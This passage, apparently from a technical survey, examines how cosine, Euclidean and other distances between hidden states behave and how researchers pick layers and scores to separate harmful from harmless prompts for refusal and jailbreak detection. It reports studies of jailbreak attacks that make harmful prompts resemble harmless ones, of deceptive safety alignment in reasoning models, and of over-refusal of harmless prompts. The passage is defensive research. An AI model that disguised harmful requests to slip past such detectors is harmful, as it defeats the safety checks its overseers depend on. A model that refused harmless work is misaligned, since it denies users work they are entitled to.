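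A coordinate can raise the average similarity without affecting which pairs are closest. For example, a coordinate with the value 180 in every hidden state pushes every similarity toward 1 but doesn't reflect any differences between the states. To test whether the dominant coordinates also affected which pairs were similar, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and correlated the new similarities with the original ones. In the last layer of XLNet, the similarities without the top coordinate explained only 3% of the variation in the originals, so one coordinate out of 768 had largely determined which tokens looked alike.

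They repeated the test for Euclidean distance, this time removing the coordinates with the highest variance. The table gives the share of variation in the original measure that remained explained after removing one or three coordinates:

| Model and layer | Cosine, one removed | Cosine, three removed | Euclidean, one removed | Euclidean, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 85% | 68% | 99% | 9% |
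| GPT-2, layer 9 | 92% | 49% | 99% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 82% | 23% | 91% | 33% |
| BERT, layer 6 | 34% | 34% | 99% | 99% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 5% | 5% | 43% | 43% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 21% | 21% | 99% | 99% |

Neither distance is consistently less sensitive to outlier dimensions. In the middle layers of GPT-2, three coordinates determined almost all the variation in Euclidean distance but only about half or less of the variation in cosine similarity. In BERT, cosine similarity was much more sensitive than Euclidean distance. A coordinate with a large average and a small variance would explain the BERT results, because the average cancels in Euclidean distance but not in cosine similarity. The GPT-2 results are probably due in part to the first token, which has extreme values in the dominant coordinates. A comparison of last tokens might be less affected.

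Timkey and van Schijndel's most extreme claim about Euclidean distance is that in XLNet it measures a single coordinate. Their Euclidean figures for XLNet and RoBERTa match the cosine figures to three decimals in every layer, which looks like a copying error. These figures therefore can't support the claim, though it may be true.

### Do the dominant coordinates matter to the model?

Timkey and van Schijndel also switched off one coordinate at a time in each of the last four layers, by setting its gain and bias in the normalization layer to zero, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, switching off the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity changed the probabilities very little, though often more than switching off an ordinary coordinate. In GPT-2, zeroing the gain and bias stops the next sublayer from using the coordinate but leaves it in the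 running sum, so the test may understate the coordinate's importance.

Outlier dimensions matter more in newer models. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for coordinates in the last layer that have extreme values for at least half of all inputs. They found between 4 and 38 per model and set them all to zero. This reduced the accuracy of next-token predictions from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, however, zeroing the outliers reduced accuracy by less than half a point.

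In most of the models, these outlier dimensions push predictions toward common words such as "the" and "in". That is useful to the model but has little to do with whether a request is harmful, so an outlier dimension shouldn't dominate the distance between prompts just because the model relies on it. Most of the last layer's outlier dimensions weren't outliers in earlier layers, so researchers have to identify them separately at each layer.

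### Centering

The simplest correction is to subtract an average vector m from every hidden state, which changes cosine distances but not Euclidean ones. This is now common practice; for example, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) centers everything it compares in Gemma-2, GPT-2 and Qwen-3-14B because the shared offset would otherwise dominate every similarity.

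These corrections help, but often only modestly. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) used regression to relate the cosine similarities of hidden states to the word similarities implied by the models' behavior. Centering the hidden states raised the average R² from 0.503 to 0.587. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared models with human judgments of which words are alike and found that centering improved most models slightly.

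Holmström and colleagues scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how often a token's nearest neighbors by cosine came from other languages. Centering changed the score by only 0.003 on average, even though the models were extremely anisotropic. This can happen because a shared vector shrinks all cosine distances by the same factor when the centered hidden states have similar norms, so their order stays the same. A high average similarity therefore doesn't prove that raw cosine distance ranks pairs badly.

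Centering fails when a coordinate has an extreme variance, because subtracting the mean leaves the variance unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarities with human ratings of word pairs. They found that centering improved the agreement in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still dominated the similarity.

Centering can also exaggerate tiny differences between hidden states near the mean. If the mean is m = (100, 0), the hidden states (100, 0.1) and (100, −0.1) have a cosine distance of 2 after centering, although they are only 0.2 apart. This problem is most likely with typical prompts, so it helps to check the norms after centering and treat the shortest vectors with caution.

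### The opposite-centroids trap

When a researcher centers two classes on their pooled mean, the class centroids always point in exactly opposite directions. This is true of any data. Let a and b be the centroids of the harmful and harmless prompts, and let w be the fraction of prompts that are harmful. The pooled mean is

m = wa + (1 − w)b

Subtracting it from each centroid gives

a − m = (1 − w)(a − b)

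b − m = −w(a − b)

Both are multiples of a − b, one positive and one negative, so their cosine similarity is −1 and their cosine distance is 2, unless a and b are identical. Splitting the harmless prompts into two random halves would give the same result. A plot of this distance by layer would be a flat line at 2, which readers could easily mistake for perfect separation throughout the model.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves a more general version. If K vectors add up to zero and all have norm r, expanding the square of their sum gives

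0 = Kr² + K(K − 1)r² × (average cosine similarity)

so the average cosine similarity must be −1/(K − 1). For two classes this is −1, and for 11 classes it is −0.1. Abrahao had previously presented such averages as evidence that language models arrange categories in a regular pattern, and withdrew the claim after noticing that centering guarantees them.

The same identity explains a result in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), where centering reduced the average cosine similarity between cluster centroids in Pythia-160M from 0.362 to 0.002. The paper describes this as consistent with centroids that lie evenly around the origin, but centering would produce nearly the same average for almost any arrangement, because −1/(K − 1) is close to zero when there are many clusters. With more than two clusters, the individual similarities are still informative, because centering fixes only their average.

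One way to avoid this problem is to take the mean from a separate set of prompts. The distance can depend heavily on which prompts are used. With centroids at (100, 5) and (100, −5), subtracting a reference mean of (97, 0) gives a cosine distance of 1.47, while subtracting (60, 0) gives 0.03. If the reference texts are Wikipedia articles and the test prompts use a chat template, centering won't remove whatever the template adds to every hidden state. The reference prompts should use the same template and token position as the test prompts, and all comparisons at a given layer should use the same reference mean.

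Another option is to center on the pooled mean but compare single prompts instead of centroids. Suppose both classes are the same size, all centered hidden states have norm r, and each centered centroid has norm kr. The average cosine distance between a harmful and a harmless prompt is then 1 + k², which is 1.01 if the classes barely differ (k = 0.1) and 1.25 if they differ a lot (k = 0.5). The cosine distance between the centroids is 2 in both cases.

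The average similarity between the classes still can't be positive, so a negative value alone doesn't show that the classes differ. Shuffling the harmful and harmless labels many times and recalculating the average each time shows how negative it would be by chance.

### Standardizing

Standardizing subtracts the average and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ)/σᵢ

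Standardizing the coordinates changes both distances, because a coordinate with a large variance no longer counts for more than the others. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1, and two hidden states differ by 50 in the first and 2 in the second. The raw squared distance is 2,504, and the first coordinate contributes 99.8% of it. After standardizing, the differences are 0.5 and 2, and the second coordinate contributes 94%. This is reasonable, because a difference of 2 is large for the second coordinate, while a difference of 50 is ordinary for the first.

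Standardizing gave the most consistent improvement of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel tested against human ratings. It helped everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. After standardizing, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better, which suggests that the outlier dimensions caused the later layers' apparent decline in earlier studies.

The standard deviations should not come from the harmful and harmless prompts pooled together. Suppose that the classes are equally large, with a standard deviation of s within each class and a gap of D between their averages. The pooled standard deviation is √(s² + D²/4), so the standardized gap is

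D / √(s² + D²/4)

Suppose two equally sized classes have means that differ by g on one coordinate, and each class has standard deviation s. Dividing the coordinate by its overall standard deviation changes the gap to g/√(s² + g²/4), which cannot exceed 2. With s = 1, a gap of 2 becomes 1.41 and a gap of 20 becomes 1.99. Standardizing this way would shrink the coordinates that best separate the classes. Using the standard deviation within each class, or that of a separate set of prompts, avoids this.

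Standardizing also amplifies coordinates that hardly vary, some of which may contain only noise. It treats each coordinate separately, so it can't fully correct for a dominant direction spread across many coordinates.

### Removing the top principal components

A method called "all-but-the-top" handles directions that don't line up with a single coordinate. It centers the hidden states, finds the k principal components with the most variance, p₁ to pₖ, and subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along them:

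x′ = (x − m) − [p₁·(x − m)] p₁ − … − [pₖ·(x − m)] pₖ

Removing components can only shrink Euclidean distances or leave them unchanged, but it can raise or lower cosine distances. Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath, who proposed the method in 2018, suggested removing about one component per hundred coordinates, or about 41 for a model with 4,096. The results are sensitive to this number. In the last layer of RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel got better agreement with human ratings by removing one component than by removing seven. In the last layer of GPT-2, removing components didn't help much, however many they removed.

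*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models, using seven datasets of sentence pairs. In models where a few directions held much of the variance, removing those directions recovered most of the performance that cosine similarity had lost. The same correction changed little in the other models.

Removing the top components can also remove the difference a researcher wants to measure. If half the prompts are harmful and the classes are well separated, the direction with the most variance may be the one from the harmless centroid to the harmful one. In the opening example, if the prompts within each class vary little, the first component is the vertical axis, and removing it leaves both centroids at (0, 0).

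Holmström and colleagues show that the risk of losing information by removing the top components depends on the model. They trained probes to recognize which of ten languages a hidden state came from. In the middle layers of Qwen3, probes that received only the components holding 98% of the variance did no better than guessing, while probes that received the remaining components were 96% to 99% accurate. Removing the top components would therefore lose almost no information about language. In OPT and XGLM the pattern was reversed. But in those models it took hundreds or thousands of components to hold 98% of the variance, so the result doesn't show what removing 41 would do.

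Finding the components on a separate set of ordinary prompts reduces the risk. Summing their squared cosine similarities with the difference-of-means direction also helps, because the sum is the fraction of the squared distance between the centroids that is lost when the components are removed. If the sum is 0.6, removing them deletes 60% of that squared distance.

### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

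Whitening goes further than standardizing. It rescales the hidden states along their principal components so that every direction has a variance of one and no two coordinates are correlated. If C is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together, the whitened hidden state is

z = C^(−1/2) (x − m)

The Euclidean distance between two whitened hidden states is the Mahalanobis distance between the original ones:

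√((x − y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − y))

After whitening, Euclidean distance measures a difference between two hidden states relative to how much hidden states vary in that direction. Whitening also changes cosine distance, which then depends on the angle between the whitened vectors.

Whitening needs far more samples than most studies of harmful prompts have. After centering, 400 hidden states vary in at most 399 directions. With 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,697 directions have an estimated variance of zero, so the covariance matrix C has no inverse. Many programs skip those directions, but this creates a worse problem because whitening n prompts with their own covariance matrix then puts every pair at the same distance, √(2(n − 1)), as long as the prompts vary in all n − 1 possible directions.

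Three prompts form a triangle, and only an equilateral triangle has equal variance in every direction, so whitening stretches any triangle until its sides are equal. In the same way, 400 prompts would all be about 28.2 apart after whitening, with a cosine similarity of −0.0025 between every pair. A harmful prompt would be as far from another harmful prompt as from a harmless one.

Whitening needs many more samples than coordinates to be accurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, so no correction is needed. With twice as many samples as coordinates, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening would then stretch some directions by a factor of 3.4 and shrink others by a factor of 1.7, purely from sampling noise. With ten times as many samples as coordinates (about 41,000 for this model), the estimates would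 still range from about 0.47 to 1.7.

A common remedy is to add a small number, called a ridge, to the variance in every direction before inverting the covariance matrix. Holmström and colleagues added 0.0001 to keep their matrices invertible. A ridge much smaller than the noise leaves most of the amplification in place, while one much larger than all the variances makes the result nearly proportional to ordinary Euclidean distance. The ridge should therefore be set relative to the typical variance at each layer, and conclusions that depend on its exact value aren't trustworthy.

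Another remedy is to keep only the top 50 or so components and whiten those, which requires far fewer samples. But this discards any information in the low-variance directions, which in Qwen3 contained nearly all the information about language.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the numbers in each hidden state with their ranks, from smallest to largest, and correlates the two lists of ranks. The largest coordinate gets the same rank whether its value is 8,000 or only slightly above the rest. The method doesn't need an average or covariance matrix computed across many hidden states, so it works even with two prompts.

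On ranks, the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance disappears. If there are n coordinates without ties and E is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of ranks, the rank correlation is

1 − 6E² / (n(n² − 1))

so a smaller distance always means a higher correlation.

Rank correlation improved agreement with human ratings in every layer that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, though often by less than standardizing did. In Parupudi's comparison, rank correlation outperformed cosine similarity in the nine models where a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance, with an average gain of 0.053 in correlation with the correct labels. In the other ten models, the best alternative to cosine gained only 0.001.

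That share of variance is easy to calculate and indicates whether outlier dimensions are likely to be a problem. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, each would account for 0.02% of the variance if it were spread equally. The 1% cutoff comes from tests on sentence similarity, so it may not suit harmful prompts.

Converting coordinates to ranks doesn't remove a shared offset. If four coordinates have averages of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and vary by only 0.1, every hidden state has the same ranks, so every pair has a rank correlation of 1. Centering before ranking fixes this but requires a reference mean.

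## Finding the layers where harmful and harmless prompts separate

Researchers who study refusal usually have to choose a layer as well as a distance measure. They want to find where harmful requests start to look different from harmless ones, so that they can place a detector there or protect those layers during later training. They usually compute the average cosine similarity at each layer for pairs of harmless prompts and for pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt, then look for the layer where the two averages diverge. But that layer depends on the distance measure, and the averages can diverge for reasons unrelated to harm.

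### The safety-layers study

Most of this work follows *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025). It tested four chat models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, and compared the last token's hidden states for randomly chosen pairs of questions. It also plotted the angular gap, the average angle for mixed pairs (one harmful and one harmless question) minus the average angle for harmless pairs. In each model, the curves for mixed and harmless pairs stayed close together for the first few layers, moved apart quickly in the middle layers, and then stayed roughly the same distance apart.

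Three of the four models have public base versions, which have had no alignment training. The base versions didn't show the same gap, so *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* concludes that alignment training creates the "safety layers". Another explanation is that base models haven't been trained on chats, so they are less likely to gather the meaning of a whole request in its last token. Comparing prompts on two harmless topics, such as cooking and programming, would help to test this explanation. If those curves also separate in the chat model but not in the base model, the method is measuring how chat models summarize requests in general.

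The curves give only a rough range of layers. To find its exact ends, the study multiplied all the weights in a block of layers by a constant and counted how many questions the model refused out of 731 that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. It then extended the block one layer at a time. With a constant above 1, adding a layer that contributes to safety should increase refusals, while adding any other layer should reduce them by diluting the effect of the safety layers. The block therefore ends where refusals peak, or where they reach their minimum if the constant is below 1.

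Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated both steps. The curves held up well. With nine new sets of harmful questions, they had the same three phases in nearly the same places. But the harmless questions were the same 100 every time, so the test doesn't show whether the result depends on those. The second step failed:

| Model | Safety layers in the original study | Upper end in the replication |
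|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6 to 12 | Peaks at 13, 16 and 28 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6 to 14 | Peaks at 16, 20, 24 and 29 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6 to 11 | No clear peak on the original questions |
| Phi-3-mini | 11 to 15 | Apparently the last layer on the original questions, no minimum on the others |

The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge. It agreed closely with a human on a sample of answers, but the different counting method could explain some of the mismatch with the original numbers. It can't explain why the peaks moved on two new sets of alarming questions, because they used the same judge for those. They kept the lower end of each range fixed, so nobody has checked that end this way. The results firmly support a gap between the curves for these prompts, but not the exact ranges.

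### Which pairs to compare

Comparing mixed pairs only with harmless pairs can produce a gap even if the two classes point the same way on average. To see why, scale every hidden state to norm one and average the results within each class. Call the averages a (harmless) and b (harmful). Each is shorter than one, and the more scattered the class, the shorter its average. For randomly chosen pairs of different prompts, the expected cosine similarities are

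harmless pairs: ‖a‖²

harmful pairs: ‖b‖²

mixed pairs: a·b

Suppose hidden states are scaled to unit length, and their mean is a = (0.9, 0) for harmless prompts and b = (0.6, 0) for harmful ones. The two means share a direction, but the harmful prompts are more scattered. Harmless pairs then have an average cosine similarity of 0.81 and mixed pairs 0.54, a gap of 0.27. If the means were swapped, making the harmless prompts more scattered, harmless pairs would average 0.36 and mixed pairs would still average 0.54, so mixed pairs would look more alike than harmless pairs.

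Averaging the two within-class similarities before subtracting fixes most of this:

(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/2 − a·b = ‖a − b‖²/2

In the example, this gives 0.045 whichever class is more scattered. The result is zero only if the two averages coincide, so it's a better curve to plot than the gap between mixed and harmless pairs. It requires harmful pairs, which can be formed from the hidden states already collected.

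*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* used only harmless pairs as its baseline to locate safety layers. It reported the same pattern of curves in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 500 pairs of each type. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the malicious ones came from jailbreak attacks, which try to trick a model into answering harmful requests. Jailbreak prompts often differ from ordinary instructions in style and length as well as intent.

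In a second experiment in the same paper, harmless prompts that models tend to refuse had higher cosine similarity to malicious prompts than ordinary prompts did. Probes trained on ordinary and malicious prompts also tended to classify them as malicious. The paper's interpretation is that the models misjudge these prompts. But the prompts were chosen to sound alarming, so the similarity could also come from shared topics and vocabulary. If it does, some of the gap between ordinary and malicious prompts in the first experiment probably does too.

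*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* used the method to compare two stages of reasoning models' output. It measured harmful pairs as well as mixed pairs, and found that the similarity of mixed pairs fell much further in the deep layers at the start of the final answer than at the start of the reasoning. It concludes that these models distinguish harmful requests more strongly when they answer than when they reason. However, the study measured harmless pairs only at the reasoning stage, so the answer stage lacks a full baseline. It also reached the answer stage by inserting a marker that made the model skip its reasoning, so the results don't show what happens after a model has reasoned about a request.

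*Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) found higher similarity between two harmless prompts than between a harmful and a harmless prompt in four reasoning models. An attack that put 16 examples before the harmful prompts made them more similar to the harmless ones in most layers, which the paper takes as a sign that the attack disguises them. The paper doesn't test harmless prompts with the same 16 examples in front, so it's hard to know how much of the change comes from the added text itself.

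### JBShield and the lowest-similarity rule

Some methods skip the within-class baseline entirely. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, present a defense against jailbreaks that begins by choosing a layer for detecting harmful content. They pair n harmful prompts at random with n harmless ones and calculate, at each layer,

S = (1/n) × [cos(harmful₁, harmless₁) + … + cos(harmfulₙ, harmlessₙ)]

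The rule is to choose the layer with the lowest S. Suppose that at one layer, pairs within a class have an average similarity of 0.90 and mixed pairs have 0.80, while at another the figures are 0.50 and 0.48. The rule picks the latter, where the classes barely differ, because all prompts are less alike there. This could easily happen in the last two layers, where average similarity often falls sharply.

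JBShield still had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.94 across five models and nine attacks when calibrated with 30 jailbreak prompts. The layers it chooses are therefore good enough for detection, but this doesn't show that they are where a model recognizes harm.

*COSMIC* uses a similar rule, keeping the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts are least similar. It reports that similarity was abnormally high throughout Gemma-2-27B and suggests that this could make a good refusal direction extremely hard to find. That doesn't follow, because the high similarity may come from a large vector that all the prompts share.

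### A different distance can choose a different layer

Even with good baselines, the choice of distance affects which layer appears to separate the prompts best. For example, three layers might each have harmful and harmless centroids of equal norm. The gap is the Euclidean distance between the centroids, and the spread is the standard deviation within each class along the line between them. Since the norms are equal, the cosine distance between the centroids is gap²/(2 × norm²).

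| Layer | Norm | Gap (Euclidean distance) | Spread | Cosine distance | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.005 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.045 | 1 |

Euclidean distance is largest at layer B, cosine distance at C, and the gap divided by the spread at A. A is the best layer for a detector. If each class follows a bell curve along the line through the two centroids, a cutoff halfway between them classifies 84% of prompts correctly at A and 69% at B or C. Neither distance accounts for how much the classes overlap. Euclidean distance is largest at B only because the hidden states there have a larger scale, and cosine distance is largest at C because the gap there is large compared with the norm.

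*CLUE* (2025), which predicts whether a model's answer is correct, found that the Euclidean distance between the centroids for successful and failed attempts rose with depth and typically peaked in the final layers. The paper interprets this as a stronger signal in deeper layers, but growth in the hidden states' norms could produce the same rise. Its two-dimensional plots are better evidence, because they show the classes overlapping less in later layers, and overlap doesn't depend on scale. Dividing the distance by the spread at each layer would show how much of the rise comes from better separation.

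The choice of distance also affects the layer at which separation seems to begin. Suppose all the norms are equal and the gap between centroids grows linearly from zero at layer 0 to its maximum at layer 20. Euclidean distance reaches 10% of its maximum at layer 2. Cosine distance is proportional to the square of the gap, so it doesn't reach 10% of its maximum until after layer 6. Someone reading the cosine plot would probably conclude that the first few layers don't separate the prompts.

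The over-refusal paper draws almost the same conclusion, stating that lower layers process malicious and normal queries "identically". Nearly overlapping curves can't establish that, because a gap of 10% of the norm gives a cosine distance of only 0.005, which is too small to see on most plots. If the spread within each group is 2% of the norm, a simple cutoff would still classify over 99% of the prompts correctly.

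Plotting the gap between prompts as an angle instead of a cosine gives more weight to layers where all the prompts are very similar. A fall in cosine similarity from 0.99 to 0.98 widens the angle by 3.4°, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 widens it by only 0.7°.

### Dividing by the spread

The usual way to include the spread is a Fisher score. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), which detects hallucinations, ranks layers by

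F = ‖a − b‖² / (V₁ + V₂)

Here a and b are the centroids of the two classes' raw hidden states, and V₁ and V₂ are the classes' total variances, summed over all coordinates. Multiplying every hidden state at a layer by the same factor leaves F unchanged, so norm growth shared by all prompts doesn't affect F. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) shows that a similar ratio tracks how well a linear probe can separate classes if each class varies equally in every direction.

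Real hidden states don't come close to meeting that condition, and the total variance includes variation unrelated to the classes. Suppose two layers each have 4,096 coordinates, with centroids 4 apart and a standard deviation of 2 along the line between them. In every other direction, the standard deviation is 1 at the first layer and 0.5 at the second. The second layer's Fisher score is about four times as high, although a cutoff along that line would separate the classes equally well at both layers. An outlier dimension with a huge variance can distort the score in the same way.

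Using only the spread along the difference-of-means direction avoids this. The result is Cohen's d, shown in the last column of the table above. Its best layer can still differ from a probe's, because a probe can combine several directions and give less weight to noisy ones. In one of the models in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), Cohen's d peaked at 2.20 at layer 14, but probes kept improving until layer 27. Layer 14 would be the better choice for a method that uses a single direction, and layer 27 for a trained probe.

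The same study found that the direction changes with depth. The cosine similarity between directions from adjacent layers averaged 0.76 to 0.92, but between directions from the first and last thirds of a model it averaged only 0.14 to 0.38. So projecting every layer's hidden states onto one layer's direction would make the classes seem to merge at other layers, even if they stayed equally far apart.

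### Studies that report both distances

Very few studies plot cosine and Euclidean distance layer by layer for the same harmful and harmless prompts. The informal Pythia experiment did, but differences in prompt length may explain its results. The study of deceptive safety alignment comes fairly close. It measured cosine similarity at every layer. With a larger sample of prompts, it also measured the Euclidean distance between centroids in the last layer, after standardizing the hidden states and projecting them onto two principal components. The Euclidean distances rose at the answer stage in all three models, from 18.6 to 49.6, from 8.5 to 59.1 and from 15.2 to 64.1. Both measures therefore support a stronger separation at that stage, although the skipped reasoning is a problem for both.

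*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) correlates distances between hidden states with how "evil" a fine-tuned model's answers are. For Gemma 3 models fine-tuned on insecure code, larger cosine distances went with less evil answers, but larger Euclidean distances went with more evil ones. The hidden states at the chosen layer had similar directions but widely varying norms, so Euclidean distance was almost entirely a measure of the norm (a correlation of 0.99). The norm had a correlation of 0.75 with evilness.

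### What interventions support

Experiments that change a model's layers provide evidence that doesn't depend on a distance measure. They mainly support the broad claim that early and middle layers matter for refusal. In the safety-layers study, freezing the chosen layers during fine-tuning led to far fewer harmful answers than ordinary fine-tuning, with similar task performance. *Panacea* (2025) found that early and middle layers contributed most to safety in Llama-2-7B, and cites other experiments with similar results. In one, disabling the first 10 layers of the chat version almost completely broke its safety mechanisms. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because disabling that many early layers would damage nearly everything a model does.

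The interventions don't agree on a precise range. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, found several critical layers among the early ones. *SLDR* (2026) found that strengthening some layers increases refusal and strengthening others reduces it. That offers another explanation for the peaks in the safety-layers study by Li and colleagues. Refusals may fall when the block grows because the new layer works against refusal, rather than because it dilutes the others. If the two kinds of layer alternate, refusals would peak several times, as they did in that study.

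Interventions and distances can also point to different layers without either being wrong. An early layer may flag a dangerous word at its own token, and attention may carry that information to the last token several layers later. Changing the early layer would then affect refusal, but the last token's hidden states would separate only in the middle of the model. And because the hidden state is a running sum of layer outputs, a wide gap at layer 20 may come entirely from layer 12. Where the gap grows is therefore a better clue to which layers produce it than where it is largest.

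Researchers can choose a layer for steering by testing how candidates affect the model's behavior, without measuring distances. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests difference-of-means directions this way, measuring how much removing each direction reduces refusals of harmful prompts, how much adding it increases refusals of harmless ones, and how much removing it changes the model's other predictions.

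### Controls

Shuffling the labels shows how large the distance at each layer would be by chance, which is as useful for raw distances as for centered ones. With n prompts per class, the Euclidean distance between shuffled centroids is typically about √(2V/n), where V is the total variance. For 100 prompts per class, that's 8.5 at a layer where √V is 60, and 85 at a layer where √V is 600. A real distance of 20 at the first layer would be much stronger evidence of separation than a distance of 90 at the second.

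This only establishes that the two sets of prompts differ in some way. Testing whether they differ in harmfulness requires harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in topic, wording and length. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a measure based on the model's uncertainty at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B clearly separated harmful prompts from routine requests, but did much worse when the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, where many of them involve drugs or crime. The choice of harmless prompts would probably affect cosine and Euclidean distance too, though that study didn't use either.

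Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts are better still. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses 100 pairs built from the same templates. Hoffend (2025), in a forum post on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compares each prompt with a harmless paraphrase and with a harmful variant that contains no obvious trigger words. Subtracting the cosine distance to the paraphrase from the distance to the harmful variant gives a curve that is less sensitive to rewording in general. The paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the harmful variant does. If it changes less, the subtraction will remove too little of the effect of rewording.

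Held-out prompts matter most for measures that use the difference-of-means direction. Suppose two classes don't really differ, and each has 100 prompts with a standard deviation of 1 in all 4,096 directions. The centroids will still be about 9 apart by chance. If a researcher projects the same prompts onto the line between the centroids, Cohen's d will be about 9, which looks like perfect separation. On new prompts it will be about zero. Real hidden states vary mainly in fewer directions, so the error is usually smaller, but even 100 equally variable directions would give a d of about 1.4.

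*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) chooses layers with a separate validation set. It checks whether the new prompts give a similar direction, how often prompts are nearest to the correct centroid, and how far safe prompts fall from the boundary. It rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across the layers and adds the three scores. The rescaling can give too much weight to a score that barely varies. If nearest-centroid accuracy ranges only from 97% to 98% across the layers, that one-point difference counts as much as the full range of another score.

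Picking the best of 32 layers also favors layers that separate the prompts well by chance, so the final separation should be measured on prompts that weren't used to choose the layer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* chooses its layers before running any interventions, and looks for the earliest sustained signal instead of the largest one. Resampling the prompt pairs and choosing again shows how stable the choice is. If the chosen layer varies between 12 and 18, the report should give that range instead of a single layer.

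## Scoring and ranking single prompts by harmfulness

Comparing averages can show that a model separates harmful from harmless prompts, but a detector has to score each prompt individually. The usual scores use the harmful and harmless centroids, or the direction between them. They often classify a prompt the same way but can still rank prompts differently by harmfulness. Many papers report that one score works well, but few vary only the distance measure, so there is little evidence for preferring one score over another.

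### Scores and their boundaries

Let a be the harmful centroid, b the harmless centroid and w the difference-of-means direction, (a − b)/‖a − b‖. Two common scores for a prompt with hidden state x are

projection = w·x

cosine with the direction = w·x / ‖x‖

Other scores compare x with the centroids themselves, and call the prompt harmful if it is nearer to a than to b. For Euclidean distance, expanding both squares gives

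‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖² = 2(a − b)·x − (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²) = 2‖a − b‖ × (w·x − w·(a + b)/2)

The ‖x‖² terms cancel, leaving the projection of x minus the projection of the midpoint between the centroids, all multiplied by a constant. Picking the nearest centroid by Euclidean distance is therefore the same as putting a cutoff on the projection, halfway between the centroids. The boundary is a plane through the midpoint, perpendicular to w.

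By cosine distance, x is nearer to a if x·a/(‖x‖ ‖a‖) is larger than x·b/(‖x‖ ‖b‖). Here ‖x‖ cancels, which leaves

(a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖)·x > 0

This boundary is a plane through the origin. If the centroids have equal norms, both rules reduce to (a − b)·x > 0, so they classify every prompt identically, even if the prompts' norms vary widely.

If the centroids have unequal norms, Euclidean and cosine distance can give a prompt different labels. Take a harmful centroid at (12, 16), with norm 20, and a harmless one at (10, 0), with norm 10. A prompt at (6, 6) has a Euclidean distance of 11.7 from the harmful centroid and 7.2 from the harmless one, so it is labeled harmless. Its cosine distance is 0.01 from the harmful centroid and 0.29 from the harmless one, so under cosine distance it is labeled harmful. Centroids can have unequal norms even if all the hidden states have the same norm, because the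 average of a more scattered class has a smaller norm. If the centroids differ only in norm, cosine distance gives a tie for every prompt.

A cutoff of c on the cosine with w instead selects the prompts with w·x ≥ c‖x‖, which fill a cone around w with its tip at the origin. The cone's boundary is a plane only when c = 0.

### How the scores rank two prompts

Suppose the harmful centroid is (10, 5) and the harmless one is (2, 5), so w is (1, 0). One prompt has the hidden state (12, 35), with norm 37, and another has (8, 6), with norm 10. Each difference in the table is the distance to the harmless centroid minus the distance to the harmful one, so a higher value means a more harmful prompt.

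| Score | (12, 35) | (8, 6) | Looks more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto w | 12 | 8 | (12, 35) |
| Cosine with w | 0.32 | 0.80 | (8, 6) |
| Euclidean distance to the harmful centroid | 30.1 | 2.2 | (8, 6) |
| Euclidean distance to the harmless centroid | 31.6 | 6.1 | (12, 35) |
| Cosine distance to the harmless centroid | 0.001 | 0.146 | (8, 6) |
| Difference of squared Euclidean distances | 96 | 32 | (12, 35) |
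| Difference of Euclidean distances | 1.6 | 3.8 | (8, 6) |
| Difference of cosine distances | −0.29 | 0.13 | (8, 6) |

The hidden state (12, 35) has a larger component along the harmful direction, but that component is a smaller share of the whole vector. We need a human rating, or a look at what the model does with each prompt, to decide which prompt is more harmful, because this can't be determined from geometry.

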